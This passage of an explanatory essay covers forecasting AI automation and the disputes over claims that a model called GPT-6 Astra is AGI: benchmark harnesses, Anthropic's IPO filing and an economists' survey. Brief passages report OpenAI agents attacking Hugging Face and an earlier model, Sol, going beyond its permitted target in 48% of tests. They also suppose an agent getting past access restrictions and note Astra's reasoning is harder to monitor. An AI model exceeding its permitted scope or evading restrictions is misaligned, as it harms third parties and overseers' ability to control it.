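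Neither factor should rise to 1. A score of 50% doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated in certain projects or spread across all of them. Part of the usability discount also remains, because the projects involve no contact with clients and, as Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes, no long-term evaluation.

Another measure from the same benchmark, "autoflation", also includes cost. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the percentage fall in the total cost of all the projects when each one goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, that can complete it. A forecast that starts from autoflation therefore doesn't need a separate cost factor.

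There is a simple test for overlap: if this obstacle vanished tomorrow, would the starting score rise?

| Starting evidence | Obstacles already included | Still to apply |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval win-plus-tie rate | Quality of a single result | Reliability, cost, usability, adoption |
| METR's 80% horizon | Reliability up to 80% | Any stricter reliability, cost, usability, adoption |
| Remote Labor Index automation rate | Part of reliability and usability | The rest of both, cost, adoption |
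| Autoflation | The same, and cost | The rest of reliability and usability, adoption |
| Unaided success in a company's own records | Reliability at the measured rate, most of usability | Any stricter reliability, cost, adoption elsewhere |

### Factors that move together

Suppose five teams each test a different factor across all 100 task types, instead of only the types that passed the earlier tests. They find that 70, 60, 80, 60 and 40 types pass their respective tests. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%, but that assumes the five properties are unrelated. The number of types that pass all five tests could be anywhere from 0, if the failures overlap as little as possible, to 40, if the same easy types pass every test.

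The true number is probably well above 8 in that case, because clear instructions and checkable results make it easier for AI to do a task at all, and to do it reliably and cheaply. The remedy is to ask each team only about the task types that remain after the earlier discounts. For instance, of the task types that AI does reliably and cheaply, how many could it also do with a firm's own files and staff?

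Even with conditional factors, the forecaster's *uncertainty* about them is linked. Suppose each of the five factors is equally likely to take its cautious or its fast value. If they vary independently, the average forecast is 18%, and the chance of a result above 30% is 2 in 32, or 6%. If all five are cautious together or fast together, the average is 23% and the chance of exceeding 30% is 50%. The real situation is between these two cases, because one much better model would raise ability, reliability and usability at once, but a serious accident could slow adoption while the technology kept improving. A forecaster who treats the factors as independent will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of extreme results.

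### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

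Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and reasoning, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's wiki entry *Multiple stage fallacy* says that a low starting probability may have been reasonable and that the likelier mistake was about the last stages. A candidate who has won four times is probably much stronger than he first seemed, and people find it hard to revise their view that far when they only imagine the wins. They also tend to give middling probabilities to everything, so a sceptic who lists enough stages can make any outcome look nearly impossible. And they overlook other routes to the same result. Yudkowsky considers the method doomed and advises against using it.

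Splitting the adoption factor into steps can easily make it too low. The insurer that wanted a system for settling car claims had six steps to get through. If each step has an 80% chance, which sounds generous, the chance of completing all six is 0.8⁶ = 26%. That cuts the cautious adoption factor from 0.4 to 0.26 and the forecast from 8% to 5%, without any new evidence about insurers. To keep the factor at 0.4, the six steps need an average of 86% each. It is a good habit to estimate a factor whole, then in pieces, and to find out why the two estimates disagree.

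Yudkowsky's other example was a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. The blogger, jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional all along. For example, he had thought that reviving someone as a computer simulation was fairly unlikely to prove too expensive, because a world that had got that far would have very cheap computing. He conceded that imagining such a world is hard and that an early version of his model gave too much weight to miscellaneous failures. But he pointed out that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and that it works much better than guessing the total.

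His reply is right about the arithmetic, since multiplying truly conditional factors gives the exact share that passes every stage. The comparison with website sales is weaker support, because a business can count thousands of real visitors at every step, while a forecaster has to imagine the task types of 2028. If AI is able, reliable, cheap and usable in 62 of 100 task types, suppliers will be selling it hard and competitors will be using it, so adoption should be faster than it is now. This is a reason for the fast set's higher adoption factor.

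The chain also misses task types that reach the same outcome in another way. Firms may give AI work that it does worse than a professional, because customers will accept the lower quality at the price. If that happens in a tenth of the 30 types that fail the cautious ability test, it adds three types and raises the forecast from 8% to 11%. In the fast set, only ten types fail that test, so it adds one. Staff can also start using AI before their employer adopts it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms report using it in a business function.

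### Matching the discounts to the decision

A firm deciding whether to replace staff can drop the adoption factor, because it doesn't need to know how many other firms will do the same. That leaves 20% of task types in the cautious set and 62% in the fast one. The firm still has to allow time for its own changeover. It also needs the AI to succeed consistently, so it should set the reliability factor by its own tolerance for error.

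Applying the reliability discount to misuse understates the risk, because an attacker, like the system that searches for a proof, can keep trying and may need only one success. An attacker who succeeds in only 5% of tries has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50. The other factors also differ for an attacker, because no client has to accept the work, nobody else has to adopt the system, and the break-even price depends on what the attack is worth. Catching failed tries can reduce the risk. If each failed try has a 10% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attempt, the chance of ever succeeding drops to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 34%.

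The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose an agent gets past a restriction on its access in one task out of 100,000. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day has a 10% chance of this happening on a given day and a 95% chance within a month. An employer would consider an agent that behaves properly 99.999% of the time extremely reliable, but the person responsible for security has to worry about the rare exceptions.

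An AI company that uses its own system faces few adoption barriers. With an adoption factor of 0.9, the cautious set gives 18% instead of 8%. That 18%, or a higher figure for software work, is the better starting point for forecasting how much AI will speed up AI research.

### What to write down

A forecaster should record the date of the forecast, the deadline and a rule for settling it, such as a survey of large firms covering December 2028. The record should also include a fallback in case the survey changes, since the US Census Bureau has changed the wording of its AI question twice within a year. Benchmark scores can change too. The Decoder reports that Fable 5's first score on the Remote Labor Index covered only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators could finish. The forecaster should state which version of a score counts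 and what happens if it is incomplete.

A range such as "8% to 37%" can't be scored, so the forecaster turns it into probabilities. Someone who finds the cautious set more convincing might give a 70% chance that AI mainly does at least five of the 100 task types, a 40% chance that it does at least ten, and a 15% chance that it does at least 20.

Next comes the evidence that would change these numbers, with the size of the change fixed in advance:

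- If surveys at the end of 2027 find more than half of workers using generative AI in most of the 100 task types, adoption rises to 0.6.
- If two-thirds of affected firms still report in late 2027 that AI only augments tasks, adoption falls to 0.2.
- If the Remote Labor Index passes 50% before 2028, ability and reliability move to their fast values.

The number of business functions that use AI is a better measure to track than the number of employees who have a chatbot. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to report job cuts, but use in workers' tasks had no significant link to cuts after controlling for the breadth of functions and investment. Firms' own plans will help near the end of the forecast period, because they have recently been a good guide to adoption six months ahead.

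The usual way to judge a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The table averages the score over the three thresholds for the cautious forecaster and for a rival who gives 95%, 85% and 70%.

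| Task types AI mainly does | Cautious forecaster | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes the chance is 15% expects a score of about 0.13 by writing 15%, and 0.25 by writing 50%. But the three thresholds depend on a single result, so they amount to little more than one test, which a forecaster can win by luck. Asking the same question about the end of 2027, and separately for law, finance and design, would give more scores, some of them a year sooner.

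## Why different parties read the same claim differently

Most people who argue about AI in public never write down their definition, their evidence or how far they discount claims, so they can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. That happened in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two prominent executives declared that AGI was here.

### What Brockman and Huang said

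At a briefing on 3 September, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He expected people to look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created. AGI Society quotes him saying more plainly in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

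As evidence, Brockman stressed Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored seven points higher. Brockman also pointed to Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games.

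### Two scores on one test

ARC Prize ran Astra on those games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote on earlier moves. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

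| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features, the score barely depends on how much the model reasons. So Astra's main difficulty on the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already worked out. The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize disagrees and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

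The standard harness shows how Astra compares with other models, while the second harness shows what a developer can get out of Astra. Many reports mixed the two scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted comparison of 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model, and acknowledges that The Next Web's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

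The press also disagreed about access. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the second harness inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web reports that it uses documented features open to anyone. Both can be right, because any developer can use these features with OpenAI's models, but a rival can't add them to its own models. A rival's model can still benefit from a harness made for it. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built. If the games were comparable, much of Astra's apparent lead over Opus 5 came from the software around the two models.

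OpenAI also changed some published figures after the launch. Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers containing invented information on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% rather than 99.9%. That difference has an innocent explanation, since 98.6% is the score at maximum effort and 99.9% is the score at high effort, and OpenAI states that it reports the best result from any effort level.

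Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under varied conditions until the score improves. If repeated runs of a test vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs will be about three points above the average. That is enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models, but it can't explain a gap of 37 points between two harnesses. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggests that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

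### What each reader wanted to know

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before launching the benchmark, it expected AI to need far more moves than people, even in games the AI solved. Astra needed fewer, and ARC Prize acknowledged that the difference it had predicted no longer held. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success in them is weak evidence of skill at tasks that have neither. ARC Prize had also stated at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its verdict would have been the same if Astra had scored 99.9% on the standard harness. The argument over harnesses is about how good Astra is, and has almost no bearing on whether ARC Prize should call it AGI.

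AGI Society reviewed Astra's record on tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, Steve Wozniak's challenge to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's test of whether a machine can hold ordinary jobs. For the imitation game, AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and Astra has not been tested on several other abilities. The objection is that evidence is missing, and someone could supply it without settling any question of definition.

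Gary Marcus answered Huang by citing the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, which set a much higher standard for AGI than Brockman appears to use. Someone could agree with Marcus that no AI has completed any of the tasks and still call Astra AGI.

Two Australian academics objected on different grounds. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His definition of AGI is demanding because it covers all human cognitive abilities, but others can check his prediction. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argues that AGI has no stable definition to measure Astra against. She also objects to using economic value as the threshold, since what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI,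 but her argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can tell whether it has.

Business users have little reason to care about the label. They want to know whether Astra is worth its price for their work, and two customers can accept the same results but decide differently because their work differs. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, and Live Science puts the extra cost at about 75% per task on general tests. Both models scored 61 on the version of Artificial Analysis's index in use at launch, and Astra led by six points only after the firm switched to harder tasks. A customer whose work resembles the old index would have paid about 75% more for no improvement. But on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that involve several applications, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol. If those scores are shares of tasks completed, and the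 same extra cost applies, each completed task costs about 23% less with Astra than with Sol (1.75 × 18.1 ÷ 41.4 ≈ 0.77).

Customers were already resisting AI prices before Astra. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a consultant who said one company had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The customers quoted on OpenAI's launch page are happier, but OpenAI chose them. At one of them, the legal AI company Harvey, the head of applied research compared Astra's approach to that of a discerning lawyer.

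People who worry about misuse or loss of control focus on other results on the same page, which matter whether or not Astra is AGI. OpenAI reports that Astra has reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity under its own safety framework. On a test of working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. An employer would look at the first-attempt figure, but the higher one is more relevant to an attacker, who can keep trying. In tests that OpenAI designed after its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July, Sol went beyond its permitted target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, which gives outsiders good reason to want to repeat the permitted-target tests themselves.

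| Reader | Question | Conclusion | Main difference from Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Can it learn any skill as efficiently as a person? | A big advance, but not shown to be AGI | Evidence |
| AGI Society | How has it done on the proposed tests? | Nobody has run many of them | Evidence |
| Marcus | Can it do eight of ten very hard tasks? | None so far | Definition |
| Walsh | Does it match all human cognitive abilities? | Almost certainly not | Definition |
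| Johnson | Is there anything stable to measure? | No | Definition |
| Business users | Is it worth the price for our work? | It depends on the work | Discounts for cost and reliability |
| Safety researchers | What could it do in its worst run? | Enough to need strong safeguards | Discounts, because an attacker needs only one success |

### The exchange in Nature

*Nature* had published an essay making a more careful version of the argument earlier in 2026. In it, Chen and colleagues held that human-level intelligence is already here, citing language models' success in the Turing test among other evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that this conclusion rests on a weakened definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust and flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and they cite a similar formal definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published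 in 2007.

They also dispute the evidence. A much older chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting conversational tricks and gullible judges. In medical studies, models stayed accurate when researchers removed essential information, which suggests that they had not been using it. Small changes to the questions also made the models unstable. When people and models judged the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement while the models remained confident.

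Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, but nobody takes this as evidence that pigeons reason abstractly. Legg and Hutter, however, define intelligence by behaviour, as how well an agent achieves its goals across environments, so a system that did so everywhere would qualify however it worked inside. The pigeon argument seems stronger as a prediction that systems which find the right answers in the wrong way will fail when conditions change. Astra's results on unfamiliar games, which came months after the reply, are some evidence against that prediction, but they don't refute it, because the games are much tidier than a hospital or a newsroom.

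Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a third kind of argument in their reply. They find it hard to reconcile general intelligence with evidence that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI. But slow adoption could also explain the low returns, so this part of the dispute is about how far to discount the claim.

### One company, several audiences

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. Of its 335 pages, 93 (28%) describe risks. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with SpaceX's filing, which used 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%).

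Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models may improve too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. The filing also covers ordinary risks, such as losing key staff. It says almost all of these "could" happen, without giving a probability or date.

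Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, are much more specific elsewhere. The company said in March 2025 that powerful AI would emerge by early 2027. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

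The public forecasts and the filing are consistent but serve different purposes. A public forecast is meant to persuade governments and other companies to prepare, and a date makes it more urgent. Investors in the United States can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out an important risk, and a company that warned them has a better defence. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat the filing's 93 pages of warnings as predictions, or the missing dates as a sign that Anthropic has abandoned its forecast.

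Readers disagree about the filing's tone too. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company plays the danger down. He observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal business. Hsu is comparing Anthropic with ordinary companies, while Mowshowitz is comparing the filing with his own beliefs about the risk.

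Different parties could also read Anthropic's accounts differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable because the loss came from revaluing notes as the share price rose, and the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

Anthropic's spending commitments may be better evidence of what it expects than its warnings or forecasts. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts its commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that much of this cost is fixed, while revenue depends on how much customers use the models. A company that expected AI to stall would be unlikely to sign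 such contracts, so they are good evidence that Anthropic believes its forecasts. However, they also give it a strong reason to want others to believe those forecasts.

### What an incentive tells a reader

Companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate what AI can do. OpenAI sells more subscriptions if customers think Astra is AGI, and Nvidia sells more chips. Anthropic needs investors to expect rapid progress, since more than 80% of its revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that calls its models dangerous may get rules that burden smaller rivals, but it may also get limits on its own work. The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to be cautious in a prospectus, but not on a podcast.

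Critics and evaluators also have interests at stake. Marcus has built a reputation as a sceptic and has a public bet to defend. Critics who dismissed Astra would look foolish if it turned out to be AGI. ARC Prize, an evaluator, accepts donations from AI companies, though it says they have no influence on its testing or scores.

Treating an incentive as a refutation is a mistake, because people with something to sell are sometimes right. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that a new model meets a certain standard. The developer would announce success 90% of the time if the model met the standard, and 60% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the reader's estimate should be

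0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

The claim is weak evidence, but it still raises the estimate. The estimate would stay at 30% if the developer were equally likely to announce success whether or not the claim was true. It should fall only if the developer is more likely to make the claim when it is false, which is rare.

An independent test is much stronger evidence. If it passes 80% of models that meet the standard and 10% of those that don't, a pass raises the 39% probability to 84%, and a failure lowers it to about 13%. The same calculation applies to a critic who would have called any model a disappointment. Readers should look for such a test whenever the person making a claim has a strong incentive, especially a test run by people who would earn the same whatever the result.

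A statement that goes against its author's interest also deserves more weight than most claims. OpenAI gained nothing commercially by reporting that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so that report is more credible than the company's description of Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. Anthropic's risk factors are a less clear case, because they may put off some buyers but also protect the company in court.

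### Economists who agree about AI and disagree about its effects

Even if people agreed on how capable AI is, they might still disagree widely about its economic effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two issues in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 staff of AI companies and policy organisations (the "AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

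Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of freelance programming jobs that take a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks, writes Pulitzer-quality books and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do, so the scenarios already discount for cost and reliability, but not for adoption. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate 47% and the rapid 14%.

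Participants then forecast the US economy, first on their overall expectations and then assuming each scenario.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
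| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Under rapid progress, economists expect unemployment of only 6% in 2050, and AI experts expect 8%. Amodei has suggested that AI could push it to 10–20% within five years. The unemployment rate is easy to confuse with the share of adults who don't have a job, but it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. On the economists' figures, 55% of adults would be in the labor force and 94% of those would have jobs. The share of all adults with a job would therefore fall from about 60% to about 52%, a much bigger change than the unemployment rate suggests.

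Karger and colleagues attributed about 84% of the variation in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth to each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement between people accounted for the other 16%, nearly all of it about growth within a given scenario. Different views about how likely each scenario is contributed only 0.3%.

A rough calculation shows why that contribution is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress about a 7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the typical economist thinks rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth, so the difference between 7% and 20% changes the forecast by about 0.13 points. When the economists all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points. In their written explanations, they mention slow adoption, ageing populations, shortages of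 energy and chips, and how institutions respond.

The finding contradicts an analysis by Tom Cunningham, who concluded in 2025 that people disagree about the AI, not the economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that "rapid progress" may have meant different things to different participants. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about economics is about what the AI can do. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted are in the final sample, and few of those seem to share the most extreme expectations in the industry. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards past trends. However, a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 considered rapid progress more likely but gave very similar economic forecasts, as one would expect if the finding is right.

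An economist could therefore accept Brockman's claim in full and barely change their growth forecast. More benchmark results would do little to bring that economist closer to Amodei's view, but evidence on how firms reorganise once a system works would do more.

### Finding where two readers part

Two people who disagree about a claim like Brockman's can answer the following questions separately, in writing, and then compare answers. The first question they answered differently is usually the best place to start.

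1. What could the system fail at and still deserve the name? If one person would excuse a failure to make coffee and the other wouldn't, they have different definitions.
2. Which result would change your mind, and with which harness? Someone who can't name one is probably not arguing about evidence.
3. In how many of 100 types of professional task does it match a typical professional on at least half of attempts? Different numbers point to a disagreement about evidence, which a test on a random sample of tasks could narrow.
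4. How many of those types are left at the success rate and price that your work requires? An employer and a security officer may both answer correctly and give very different numbers.
5. If the system can do the work reliably and cheaply, what share of it will firms have handed over by the end of 2028? This isolates the discounts for messy work and adoption.
6. If they do hand it over, what happens to growth and employment? Two people who differ only here have no dispute about AI, and should argue about economics.
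7. Who could check your answers without gaining from the result? If both people accept the same name, they can stop arguing about each other's motives.
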